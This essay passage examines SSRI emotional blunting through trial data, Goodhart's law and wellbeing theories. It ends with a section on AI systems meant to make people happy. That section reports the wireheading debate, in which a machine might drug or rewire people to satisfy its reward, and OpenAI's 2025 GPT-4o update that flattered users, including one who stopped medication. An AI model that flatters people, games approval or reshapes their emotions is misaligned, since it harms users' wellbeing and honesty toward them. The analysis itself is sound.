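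*The effect of sertraline on networks of mood and anxiety symptoms* (Piazza, Allegrini and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same data using 21 separate items. Individually, most items improved on sertraline, especially self-loathing, feeling bad about oneself, and loss of interest and pleasure. Sleep, appetite, tiredness, guilt and crying did not change significantly. The effects were small, and none accounted for more than 2% of the variation between patients.

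The team then used network models, which estimate the drug's link to each symptom while holding the other symptoms constant. In these models, sertraline had slightly reduced sadness by week 2 but had worsened appetite, tiredness and interest in sex, and by week 6 it had also worsened sleep. These opposing changes can cancel out in a total score. If the scores for sadness, worthlessness and restlessness each fall by a point while those for sleep problems, appetite problems and tiredness each rise by a point, the PHQ-9 total stays the same and the drug appears to have had no effect.

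This probably explains only part of the result. The harm to sleep, appetite and tiredness appeared only in the network models, where patients on sertraline slept worse than one would expect from their mood. The drug may not be the cause. Suppose two patients are equally sad at week 6, one on sertraline and one on placebo. If sertraline lifts mood, the first would have been sadder without it, perhaps because her life is harder, and a hard life can also disrupt sleep. But poor sleep is also a well-known side effect of SSRIs. Loss of libido was the most consistent harm, but the PHQ-9 has no question about sex, so libido can't have hidden anything in the trial's main outcome.

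Two psychiatrists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to secondary analysis of the PANDA trial* accepted the analysis's main point, that side effects counted as symptoms can mask an improvement in mood. Sameer Jauhar noted that Scandinavian researchers had found the same pattern in company-sponsored trials. Atheeshaan Arumuham cautioned that the original trial had fixed its measures and visits in advance, so it could have missed short-lived changes between visits.

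In PANDA the total score understated the benefit, but with blunting it would overstate the benefit, because sadness and anxiety can fall by more points than inability to feel adds. Reporting each item separately would reveal both kinds of error, although single items are less reliable than a total and testing many of them produces more chance findings. PANDA is also evidence against the idea that sertraline dulls the average patient in the first three months, since loss of interest and pleasure was among the symptoms that improved most, but it can't show what happens after years of treatment.

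### Is blunting a case of Goodhart's law?

Emotional blunting may seem like an ordinary side effect, one that needs Goodhart's law no more than the nausea SSRIs also cause. Doctors usually stop trying to lower a patient's symptom score once the patient is in remission, and every drug has a maximum dose, so they don't push the score as low as it will go.

The objection is right that rating scales don't cause blunting. If SSRIs dull feeling, they do so because of how they act on the brain. But blunting can make a patient look less depressed, whereas nausea doesn't, and a loss of libido makes her look slightly more depressed on the Hamilton scale. Selecting drugs by their scores therefore gives companies and regulators some protection against drugs that reduce libido, but much less against drugs that blunt emotion.

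Drug response also shaped the MADRS. According to Demyttenaere and colleagues, Montgomery and Åsberg began with 65 items and kept the ten that changed most in patients on four antidepressants of the 1970s. A symptom those drugs did not relieve was therefore unlikely to be included, however much it mattered to patients. The scale does include "inability to feel", which suggests that those older drugs often relieved it.

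The point about doctors who don't maximize is harder to answer, and a mathematical version of Goodhart's law helps show how much one concedes by making that point. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write a measure M as the goal G plus an error, and ask what happens to G among cases selected for higher and higher values of M.

| Type | What happens as M approaches its highest value |
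|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | M stays informative about G, and G reaches its maximum |
| Benign | M stops being informative about G, but G still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | G stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | G falls to its minimum |

In one example, goal and error are unrelated, both follow a bell curve, and the goal has four times the variance of the error. Selecting for a very high M then yields a G that is on average about 0.8 times as high. So even extreme pressure on a reasonably good measure mostly produces real gains. The strong effect appears in an example where the error can occasionally be enormous and tends to be largest when the goal is low.

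Let G be how well a patient's life is going, and M the improvement in her score. Nothing in the evidence suggests the strong effect, in which the people with the best scores have the worst lives. Treatment for depression does seem to meet the definition of the weak effect, because some people with excellent scores are numb, so the average life among top scorers falls short of the best possible. But almost any imperfect measure would meet that definition. There is also something like the loss of information in the benign case. Depression scores and blunting were correlated in Goodwin's survey but not among the Thai patients in remission. A doctor may be able to use a score to find out who is ill, but learn very little from it about differences between people who have recovered.

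Dose ceilings limit the damage only if they are below the dose at which blunting starts, and nobody sets them with blunting in mind. In the San Francisco implant case, for example, the team chose the daily cap to protect the patient's sleep. The detector registered 468 events a day on average, so the cap withheld about a third of the stimulation the device would otherwise have given. Most people who report blunting on an SSRI are presumably taking an ordinary dose.

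Blunting is a side effect that the usual scores partly reward, which is a mild form of the problem Goodhart's law describes. This would have done harm if companies had dropped drugs that relieve depression without dulling emotion in favour of drugs that scored better because they dull it. No study discussed here shows that this happened, and the similar rates of blunting across the common SSRIs neither support it nor rule it out. A trial that compared several antidepressants and recorded both the ODQ and the MADRS could test part of it. If the drugs with the best MADRS totals also left patients the most numb, doctors would have reason to distrust the ranking.

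## Whether dulled feeling makes a person worse off

Even a trial that recorded both the ODQ and the MADRS couldn't show whether numbness is bad for the people who have it, because that depends partly on what makes a life go well. The argument that it can be bad has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Blunting lowers negative affect.
2. Some blunted people are no better off than they would be without the blunting, or are worse off.
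3. So lower negative affect is not the same thing as greater wellbeing.

If lower negative affect were the same as being better off, there would be no exceptions, so a single exception shows that they differ, even if many patients welcome their blunting. The woman who could not cry at her father's funeral is almost certainly better off than she was in the worst months of her depression, but the argument depends on whether she is better off than she would be if she had recovered just as well and could still cry.

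The premise that blunting lowers negative affect is nearly true by definition, but numbness can itself be distressing. In *Quotations to support and illustrate the key themes*, a young man on citalopram describes hurting himself "just to feel something". He was severely depressed, so the drug may not have been the cause, but he was clearly still suffering. The argument is about people like the woman at the funeral, whose distress has fallen.

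### Evidence that blunted people are worse off

*Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part II* (Christensen, Ren and Fagiolini, 2022) reports on the wellbeing of 752 blunted patients, who were also asked about the cause of their numbness. They filled in the WHO-5, a five-item wellbeing questionnaire scored out of 25, where a score below 13 counts as poor. Those who said they were in remission averaged 9.8. Since everyone in the survey was blunted, we can't tell how much higher similar patients without blunting would have scored. The researchers did compare each domain of the ODQ with wellbeing and with difficulty in daily life.

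| ODQ domain | Correlation with wellbeing | Correlation with difficulty in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| General reduction in emotions | −0.07 | 0.23 |
| Reduction in positive emotions | −0.47 | 0.46 |
| Detachment from others | −0.05 | 0.36 |
| Not caring | −0.27 | 0.58 |
| Antidepressant as cause | 0.06 | 0.27 |

Lost positive emotion accounts for about 22% of the variation in wellbeing as measured by the WHO-5, and general dulling for less than 1%. General dulling may do people little harm as long as they can still enjoy things, but the WHO-5 could also be missing some of the harm. It has separate questions about how often people have felt cheerful and how often they have felt calm, so a drug that made someone less cheerful and more calm could leave her total unchanged. It also has no question about grief, so a patient who couldn't mourn would lose no points for that.

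Not caring has the closest link with difficulty in daily life, perhaps because people who stop caring also stop paying bills and returning calls. Difficulty in daily life could also lead people to stop caring, or depression could cause both, and a single survey can't settle which. Of the patients in remission, 36% said that blunting significantly affected their quality of life. That is a minority, but the argument only requires that blunting affect some patients this way.

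Patients also raise numbness without prompting. In *Important adverse events to be evaluated in antidepressant trials and meta-analyses*, 1,283 patients and 40 health professionals answered an open question about side effects, and 154 of them mentioned emotional numbing. It was the most frequently mentioned effect that was missing from the researchers' own list. A 36-year-old woman found the numbing annoying in good times and helpful in bad ones, and said that not being depressed outweighed the problems. She was comparing her present state with depression, so she might be even better off without the numbing.

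### What the main theories of wellbeing imply

A theory of wellbeing is an account of what ultimately makes a life good for the person living it. The main theories differ on whether numbness makes the otherwise recovered woman worse off.

| Theory | What makes a life go well | Is she worse off for being numb? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure and freedom from pain | Yes, if she would otherwise have more pleasure than pain |
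| Priority to suffering | Above all, less suffering | No, on the strictest versions |
| Desire theory | Getting what one wants | Yes, if she wants to feel more |
| Objective-list theory | Certain goods, whether or not one wants them | Probably, in some respects |
| Haybron's view of happiness | A good emotional condition, as a large part of wellbeing | Probably |

Jeremy Bentham, who set out a classic version of hedonism in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), measured pleasures and pains partly by their intensity, which blunting reduces. In the simple model of dulled feeling, halving all feeling lowered the recovered woman's balance from 20 to 10. A hedonist would therefore call her worse off, although she suffers half as much. The hedonist can reach this conclusion without believing that suffering is noble or instructive, because joy counts as well as pain.

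In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that pleasure can't outweigh pain, and that governments should try to reduce suffering rather than maximize happiness. He was writing mainly about politics, but one can apply a milder version of the idea within a single life by counting unpleasant feeling w times as heavily as pleasant feeling. The balance in the model then becomes g × (p − wn), and dulling improves it whenever wn is larger than p. For the recovered woman, whose p is 40 and n is 20, this happens when w is above 2. If w is 3, her balance is −20 without the dulling and −10 with it.

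Someone who gives suffering absolute priority would prefer her to be numb, however much joy she lost. The argument can't persuade them, because they reject the premise that she might be worse off. But they would also have to accept that complete numbness would improve almost any life, including a very happy one.

The psychiatrist Peter Kramer, author of *Listening to Prozac*, told the US President's Council on Bioethics that the Stoics, the Epicureans and other ancient schools tried to make people relatively invulnerable to the pain of loss (*Enhancement 3*, 2002). These schools hoped to do so by changing what people believed and valued, whereas a tablet can dull grief in someone who still believes she has every reason to grieve.

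Losing a good thing may also differ from suffering a bad one. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, argues that an account of what makes people badly off doesn't simply follow from an account of what makes them well off. The numb woman misses a joy when she holds her sister's baby, but she may feel no pain in its place. She could then be worse off than if she felt the joy, yet not be badly off, and a doctor could reasonably treat her complaint as less urgent than despair.

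On a desire theory, she is worse off if she wants to mourn her father and can't, but she may not be if she wants only peace. Tully (2018), in *Parsing the Blues*, argues that depression shows desire theories to be false. Depression can remove desires instead of frustrating them, and a person who wants nothing has no unsatisfied desires, yet is plainly badly off. The same problem arises when blunting makes people stop caring. A defender could reply that earlier desires still count, such as her lifelong wish to be close to her sister's children. But people outgrow some desires without any loss, so the defender has to explain why numbness is different.

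Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Derek Parfit's examples in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) include knowledge, being a good parent and awareness of true beauty. Blunting seems to affect some of these goods. A man on paroxetine missed being deeply moved by beautiful scenery. A mother on fluoxetine felt no emotion when she comforted and cuddled her children, but she could still do both, so it is less clear that she was a worse parent.

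In *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), the philosopher Dan Haybron treats happiness as a person's overall emotional condition, including her tendency to fall into good or bad moods. A happy person in his sense feels at home in her life, engages with it and is often cheerful. The numb woman may be calm, but she lacks much of the rest, so she is less happy than her low distress suggests. Haybron considers happiness a large part of wellbeing, though not all of it, so he would probably accept that she has lost something important.

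### Whether it is good to be able to grieve

None of these theories directly settles whether she should have felt grief in particular. Philosophers say that an emotion fits its object when the object has the features the emotion responds to. Fear fits a loose tiger but not a kitten, and grief fits the death of someone who mattered. An emotion can fit without doing any good, as when fear of the tiger makes a person freeze.

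Tully uses a related idea to separate depression from ordinary sorrow. On his account, depression is an illness only if it is out of proportion to any intelligible cause or no longer connected to one. A daughter who weeps for weeks after her father's death would usually not be ill, but it doesn't follow that being unable to weep would make her worse off.

One reason to think the numb daughter is worse off is that she knows how much her father mattered but doesn't feel it, as she would if she were grieving. An Oxford interviewee described a gap like this in her response to a friend's stroke. She knew what to say to her friend, but she was "just being logical about it", when normally she would have been trying not to cry. If part of what we value in loving people is being moved by what happens to them, she had lost some of it.

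The philosopher Carl Elliott made a broader version of this point to the same panel, in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Enhancement 4* (2002). He said that someone who looks only at a person's inner wellbeing can't judge whether it fits her situation. He used an example from the novelist Walker Percy, in which two men in a New Jersey suburb both have rewarding jobs and good relationships, but one feels at home and the other feels homeless. The man who feels at home would do better on a depression questionnaire, but Percy was less sure that he was better off, because he thought that some situations call for alienation, guilt or shame. People can reasonably disagree about whether suburban life is one of them. A father's death is a clearer case, since hardly anyone doubts that it is a real loss.

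Tully goes further and argues that morally good people should pay particular attention to things that deserve negative feelings, and should therefore be unhappy. But this is a claim about virtue, and feeling the world's troubles more strongly might make someone a better person while making their life worse.

The opposing argument is that a fitting emotion needn't benefit the person who feels it. Amusement fits every good joke, but nobody is worse off for the thousands of jokes they never hear. Crying would do nothing for the woman's father, and her not crying doesn't change the fact that she loved him for years. If grief were good for mourners, we might expect their friends to hope it would last, but they hope it will ease. Some people have even regarded grief as a fault. In his *Confessions*, Augustine describes holding back his tears after his mother's death and regretting how much he grieved.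 Caring less can also help people cope. An older woman in the Oxford study said she couldn't have coped with her daughter's long troubles if she had cared as much as before, and she was certain that sertraline had helped.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks every hour of grief is valuable in itself, but it is weaker when she has lost the capacity to grieve. Blunting took away her joy at the baby as well as her tears at the funeral, whereas a friend who comforts her can ease her grief and leave her able to feel the next loss or joy.

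Painful feelings also prompt people to act. The interviewee whose friend had a stroke was slower than usual to react when her own daughter was injured. Another woman recalled thinking about suicide very calmly and almost without emotion, whereas such thoughts had come with panic when she was depressed. If panic makes some people ask for help, losing it can be dangerous. For these reasons, a few weeks of numbness may well be worth it in a crisis, but years of it are much harder to justify.

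### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. A person might float in a tank with electrodes on her brain and believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would have good reason not to plug in for life, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, as well as have the experiences. If he is right, hedonism is false, since the machine could provide more pleasure than ordinary life.

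Blunting is in some ways the reverse of Nozick's experience machine. A woman in the machine could feel the joy of holding a baby who doesn't exist, while the numb woman holds a real baby and feels very little. She isn't deceived, so people who would refuse the machine to stay in contact with reality don't have that reason to refuse blunting. In both cases, though, feelings are separated from the events that would normally cause them. Many people dislike both prospects, which suggests that they want real events and want to be moved by them. The man in Tübingen whose happiness rose with the voltage was closer to Nozick's case, although he knew what was causing his happiness.

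One Oxford interviewee came up with a similar test. She imagined a switch that would turn off all her lows, along with excitement, euphoria and hilarity, and said that anyone offered it would say no. She was taking fluoxetine and had been through depression, so she knew something of the lows it would remove. Another woman said that her SSRI blunted her, but not so badly that she would rather be depressed. The two answers are consistent, because a person can refuse to give up all her highs and still accept weaker ones to stay well.

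People may also refuse such offers partly because they are attached to the life they know. Someone who learned that they had already spent twenty years in Nozick's machine might choose to stay. Similarly, a patient who has been numb for years may not want to change, and people who have never been numb may dread numbness more than they should.

### Which self is the real one

Kramer began *Listening to Prozac* with patients who had recovered from depression, stopped the drug and later asked to go back on it, although they weren't depressed. They said that on Prozac they had been better parents or had negotiated better at work. Some felt better than they had before they fell ill, and some who had suffered early in life felt closer to the person they might otherwise have been. Kramer asked what would be wrong with using a harmless drug to move people from one normal state to another that they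 preferred. Psychotherapists have long tried to make melancholy people more cheerful, and few object. Kramer concluded that people who are uneasy about the drug already accept the goal, so they should explain what is wrong with using the drug to reach it.

Elliott conceded that people should be free to choose such a change. But he came to doubt that we can learn much about SSRIs from patients who say "I feel like myself," because he heard similar language from bodybuilders on steroids and from people who wanted a surgeon to remove a healthy leg. He thinks people now simply describe changes they welcome this way. The same doubt applies to patients who say a drug has taken away their real self. Kramer's examples also don't cover the woman at the funeral, because his patients mostly described gaining confidence or energy, while she has lost feeling.

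*Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) examines when a change is authentic, meaning true to the person. Some philosophers think each of us has a fixed inner self to discover, while others think we create ourselves by choosing. The paper places David DeGrazia closer to the second group. On his view, a new self is authentic if the person creates it honestly and autonomously. She must prefer the change and identify with that preference, and she must not have come to do so mainly through influences she would find alienating if she thought carefully about them.

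Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope object that this is little help to someone trying to work out which of her desires are really hers. Even if she approves of a desire on reflection, she can still ask whether the reflection was authentic. Pugh and colleagues answer that she should look at her values over time, and that a change is authentic if she can understand it in light of other values she already held and still holds. Their example is Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts persuade him to give up his meanness by showing him that he will die alone and despised, which he already thought would be bad.

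Suppose the woman has always valued being close to her family. She took the antidepressant partly so that she could be a good daughter and sister again, and in that respect it has made her more like herself, as many patients say of their own treatment. But her numbness at the funeral conflicts with the same values. On this view, a drug can make a person more like herself in some ways and less in others, and she doesn't have to decide whether the medicated or the unmedicated woman is the real one.

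Even a welcome change can make a person doubt her past. Leuenberger (2021), in *Losing Meaning*, discusses Kramer's patient Sam, who lost his rough edges and his interest in pornography when Prozac relieved his depression. He felt this as a loss because a style he had defended for years now seemed to be part of an illness. Leuenberger argues that a chemical explanation can deprive a feeling of its personal meaning. Sometimes this is a relief, as when a man realizes he was angry only because he was hungry. But a woman who thinks her antidepressants have stopped her from crying may start to wonder whether her earlier tears were only chemistry too.

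It is less clear how much authenticity adds to wellbeing. Pugh and colleagues suggest it may be good in itself, and they cite John Stuart Mill's defence of individuality. They also discuss people who think a treatment should be judged only by whether it makes them happier and better able to reach their goals. Either way, a patient's doctor needs to know what she values, and the drug may have changed those values.

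### Asking someone who may have stopped caring

Pugh and colleagues compare two effects of stimulating the subthalamic nucleus in Parkinson's disease. A 70-year-old man developed strong sexual urges, but between episodes he was dismayed that he couldn't control them. His values hadn't changed, so he could weigh the urges against the relief from his symptoms. Other patients become apathetic. If such a patient wants to continue stimulation only because she no longer cares about what she has lost, Pugh and colleagues would give her preference much less weight, especially if she expresses a different one with the stimulation off.

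Her approval is still some evidence that the numbness has not made her worse off. Suppose numbness makes half of all blunted patients worse off. Half of those it harms approve of it anyway because they have stopped minding, nine in ten of the others approve, and the rest complain. Then 36% of the patients who approve are worse off, compared with 83% of those who complain. On these invented figures, approval is mildly reassuring, while a complaint is strong evidence of harm. If the harmed patients approved as often as the others, a doctor could learn nothing from a patient's approval about whether she was worse off.

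Many blunted patients complain about their numbness, so being numb doesn't always stop people from minding it. Brugi and colleagues quote a man, Arthur, who had been very happy with a new partner and then, almost overnight, could feel nothing for her. He called the experience "really horrible".

If patients are asked before treatment, the drug can't affect their answers, but the illness still can. Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen (2017), in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, argue that most depressed people can make valid decisions about treatment. They cite a study in which 5.4% of depressed inpatients had impaired understanding and 7.6% had impaired reasoning. They also mention a woman who agreed to ECT because she hoped to be the one patient in 3,000 who died, and conclude that someone with that motive can't validly consent. Schlaepfer and Coenen helped develop a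 form of DBS for depression, so they have some interest in finding that patients can agree to it. Even a patient who reasons well may be unable to imagine years of numbness.

Kramer suggested that a person who is well can judge a drug more freely than one who is ill, because she isn't under pressure. Ivashchenko and colleagues similarly note that patients may assess their own condition better as their mood improves. This is a good reason to ask a patient again during treatment rather than treat what she said at her most desperate as final. But a drug that improves her judgment by lifting her mood may also make her care less about what she is judging.

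Some patients see what they were missing only after they stop taking antidepressants. One woman said she realized when she came off her tablets that she had "skated over so much in life". Her husband had noticed too, because while she was on medication she didn't sound excited when she said she was looking forward to something. Another woman, who had stopped paroxetine nine years earlier, couldn't believe how much she had cut herself off from a family she loved.

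These later judgments have weaknesses too. The woman who had skated over so much was taking citalopram when she was interviewed, so she was remembering an unmedicated period while on an SSRI again. People who have stopped may also forget how bad the depression was. And patients who dislike blunting are more likely to stop. *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part IV* cites a study of 316 patients in which 35% gave up treatment because of blunting. Surveys of current users will therefore tend to include too many people who approve of the drug, and surveys of former users too many who regret taking it.

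When a patient's answers conflict, Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill suggest trusting the state of mind whose values most people would recognize as reasonable. Pugh and colleagues object that this uses other people's values to decide who the patient really is. Beeker and colleagues similarly worry that if authenticity were a condition of consent, doctors could dismiss any choice they disliked as inauthentic. For example, a doctor who thinks everyone ought to grieve could easily dismiss a woman's gladness at feeling calm as inauthentic.

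A doctor can better judge whether dulled feeling has made a patient worse off by asking her, before treatment or early in it, which feelings she would most hate to lose, and writing down the answer. If she said then that she would gladly give up some joy to end her despair, and says the same two years later, the doctor has little reason to doubt her. If she dreaded losing her feeling for her family and now says it doesn't matter, the doctor should show her what she said and offer a cautious trial of a lower dose, but respect her decision if she declines. If she accepts and stays well, she can judge again whether the loss matters, with more of her feelings back.

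## AI systems built to make people feel better

*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) proposed machines that would learn to make people happier. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was summarizing the draft of a book he published the following year. In his plan, engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build that ability into far more intelligent machines as a permanent source of reward, so the machines would tend to repeat whatever made people happy and avoid whatever made them unhappy.

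Hibbard warned that a machine given a single number to maximize, such as average happiness, might cause the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted it to be more like a mother, who values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. He also wanted machines to predict future happiness and to take account of measures such as health and wealth.

### Changing people instead of their lives

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected that a machine could meet this goal without improving anyone's life. In a 2003 mailing list exchange, he suggested that it could give people an imaginary drug called "euphoride" or make vast numbers of tiny mannequins. The machine would seem to work well while it was too weak to do such things.

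Hibbard (2003) replied that a truly intelligent machine would have a model of the world in which happiness goes with a loving family, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness goes with loneliness and drug addiction. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. This shows that an intelligent machine would know a drugged person from a happy one, but not that it would act on that knowledge. Hibbard wants his wife to be happy, and he can hear in her voice that she is. A machine rewarded for the sound of her voice could know that she was drugged and still have no reason to stop drugging her.

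Yudkowsky later asked, in a draft book chapter, whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) answered that any superintelligent machine would recognize expressions better than people do, and wouldn't be fooled by tiny pictures. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that a machine trained on photographs of smiles might still count a microscopic model of a smiling face as a smile, because nothing in the photographs rules it out. He added that even a machine with a perfect concept of a smile might wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard now looks largely right about recognition. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models absorb human values along with knowledge from the text people write, and a current model would be unlikely to mistake a drawing for a happy person.

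Recognizing emotions more accurately doesn't help if the system can also change how the person feels. The man in Tübingen smiled genuinely at 4 volts, so a system that read faces perfectly would have rewarded raising the voltage.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, describe similar problems with other goals. An extremely powerful machine built to maximize pleasure could use drugs or brain surgery to make every sensation pleasant. One built to satisfy desires could rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground, and one built to minimize suffering could painlessly kill everyone. The simple model of dulled feeling had a milder version of this last problem, because the best outcome under that model could be no feeling at all. No existing system has anything like this power, but a doctor with an electrode can already change how a patient feels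 without changing the patient's life, and a chatbot may be able to do so to a lesser degree.

By 2004 Hibbard had revised his proposal so that people's agreement would keep training the machine to recognize happiness, and the happiness it recognized would train its behaviour. This would let the machine correct its mistakes as the world changed, but it would also make its standard for happiness depend on people it was influencing. Companies now do something similar when they train chatbots partly on what users and paid raters approve of.

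### What trials of therapy chatbots measure

The best-known trial of an AI therapist tested Therabot, a chatbot that a laboratory at Dartmouth College has been developing since 2019. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 participants Therabot on their phones for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Staff checked the chatbot's replies after it sent them and contacted the user if a reply was inappropriate.

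According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, PHQ-9 depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points among people using Therabot and 2.6 points among those on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the average reductions were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives an average reduction of 51% in depressive symptoms, but the waiting-list group improved about half as much as Therabot users did, so Therabot can account for only part of that reduction.

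The remaining difference of 3.5 points after four weeks is still large, about four and a half times the difference between sertraline and placebo in the PANDA trial. However, PANDA's patients didn't know whether they were taking the drug, whereas everyone in the Therabot trial knew whether they had the chatbot. People who sign up for a new treatment and are put on a waiting list may also be disappointed, which would make the chatbot look better.

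Besides symptoms, the trial measured satisfaction, engagement and therapeutic alliance, which usually means how well a client and therapist work together but here means the user's relationship with the chatbot. None of these measures could show whether users saw more of their friends, or whether their feelings still rose and fell with events. Only the PHQ-9's first item, on interest and pleasure, covers enjoyment.

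A smaller trial measured wellbeing as well as symptoms. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared 44 people who used a therapy app called ChatMind for three weeks with 60 who used ordinary ChatGPT and 43 who used neither. Depression symptoms, measured by the PHQ-9, fell significantly more in both chatbot groups than in the group that used neither (by 0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT). Scores on the WHO-5 wellbeing questionnaire rose slightly more (by 0.12 and 0.20), but neither difference was significant.

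The trial was too small to show that the chatbots relieved distress without making life better. Kuta and colleagues planned it to detect only very large effects, and just 39% of the ChatMind group completed every session. The therapy app also did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, so people may benefit more from putting their troubles into words, or from expecting to feel better, than from any particular kind of therapy.

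The opposite pattern appeared in a trial of Flourish, an app in which a chatbot called Sunnie suggests activities such as expressing gratitude, going for a walk or paying someone a compliment. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 American students to the app or a waiting list for six weeks, and measured pleasant and unpleasant feeling separately. By the end, students with the app reported 0.33 standard deviations more pleasant feeling than those on the waiting list. They also felt less lonely and had a stronger sense of belonging. Unpleasant feeling, depression and anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

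If the team had scored the app only on a depression scale, they would have concluded that it did nothing. But the students weren't selected for being depressed, so they had less room to improve. Calm increased in the app group, but vigour, the most energetic kind of pleasant feeling, did not change significantly in either group. More calm without more vigour could be a sign of mild dulling, but it is also what one would expect from an app that teaches mindfulness. The difference in pleasant feeling between the groups at the end was fairly clear (p = 0.002). But when the team compared how the groups changed over the six weeks, every significant result had a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, so some may be due to chance. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it.

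| System | Comparison | Depression score | Pleasant feeling | Relationships with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | Lower | One PHQ-9 item | Not measured |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT | No chatbot | Lower on the PHQ-9 | No significant difference on the WHO-5 | Not measured |
| Flourish | Waiting list | No significant difference | Higher | Less loneliness, more belonging |

None of these trials appears to have used the ODQ or tested how strongly users responded to good and bad events. They provide no evidence that a chatbot has dulled anyone's emotions, but they weren't designed to detect that effect.

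Other results are mixed. *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (ReachMD, 2026) describes a 12-week trial in which distressed students had lower anxiety scores with a chatbot than with face-to-face group therapy. *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* (Baranwal, 2026) calls the improvements modest and reports no serious adverse effects. But *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a year of access to a chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) also reports no benefit.

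A meta-analysis of young people, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, found that chatbots overall reduced depression scores by 0.43 standard deviations. The estimate for generative chatbots, which compose their own replies, was too uncertain to be statistically significant. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, also describes a modest reduction in depressive symptoms, but the trials were too weak to show whether the technology itself was responsible. Chatbots probably help some people with depression for a few weeks, but it is much less clear whether the benefit lasts or extends to other parts of their lives.

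### A model that users liked too much

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their troubles use a general-purpose one that was not trained to lower depression scores. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and within days users complained that it flattered them. They posted replies that praised plainly bad ideas, including a reply that supported a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

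OpenAI explained that it had changed several things at once, including adding a reward signal based on whether users gave replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The company thought that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, its standard tests had looked good, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

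Crowell's team saw a similar conflict between scores and expert impressions in patients whose depression scores rose as their feelings returned. At OpenAI, the numbers looked good but the experts were uneasy, and the experts were right. That doesn't mean expert impressions should always override the numbers, but when the two conflict, a company could delay a release until it has a test for the experts' concern.

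The episode is good evidence that training on immediate approval can make a chatbot worse by its maker's own standards. It is weaker evidence about users' wellbeing, because nobody published measurements of how the update affected their lives. OpenAI had also made several changes, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Affective harm

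Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, argue that AI safety research has concentrated on harms such as misinformation and bias and has neglected what AI systems do to people's emotional lives. They define an affective harm as any effect of an AI system on a person's emotions that

- sets back the person's psychological wellbeing,
- undermines their emotional autonomy,
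- impairs their ability to regulate their own emotions, or
- affects their ability to act "in the world as themselves".

Such an effect counts as a harm even if the person doesn't recognize it as one.

By their criteria, a system is affectively unsafe if it represents, infers, optimizes or influences people's emotional states and causes harm by doing so, even in normal use. Nearly every chatbot influences emotional states, because almost any conversation can affect someone's mood. Whether a chatbot is unsafe therefore depends almost entirely on whether that influence causes harm, and so on what counts as harm.

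The definition works well for the woman who couldn't cry at her father's funeral. If a chatbot rather than a drug had numbed her, it would count as harming her, even if her depression score was normal and she had no complaints. But the criteria set no minimum for the harm and don't weigh it against the benefits. A chatbot that relieved a thousand people's depression and made one of them dependent on it would therefore be unsafe. Every antidepressant would be unsafe by that standard, whereas drug regulators ask whether the benefits outweigh the harms. And if a harm can count even when the user doesn't recognize it, someone else has to identify it, and that person may simply disapprove of how the user feels.

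The harm closest to blunting is affective self-alienation, Ifländer and colleagues' term for when a person's emotional responses gradually come to reflect the system's influence more than her own history and values. Suppose a man used to feel uneasy after speaking harshly to his wife. He starts describing each quarrel to a chatbot, which always tells him he was right. After some months he no longer feels uneasy, and since the unease used to make him think again, nothing prompts him to notice that it has gone. He might then approve of the chatbot for the same reason a numb patient might approve of her drug.

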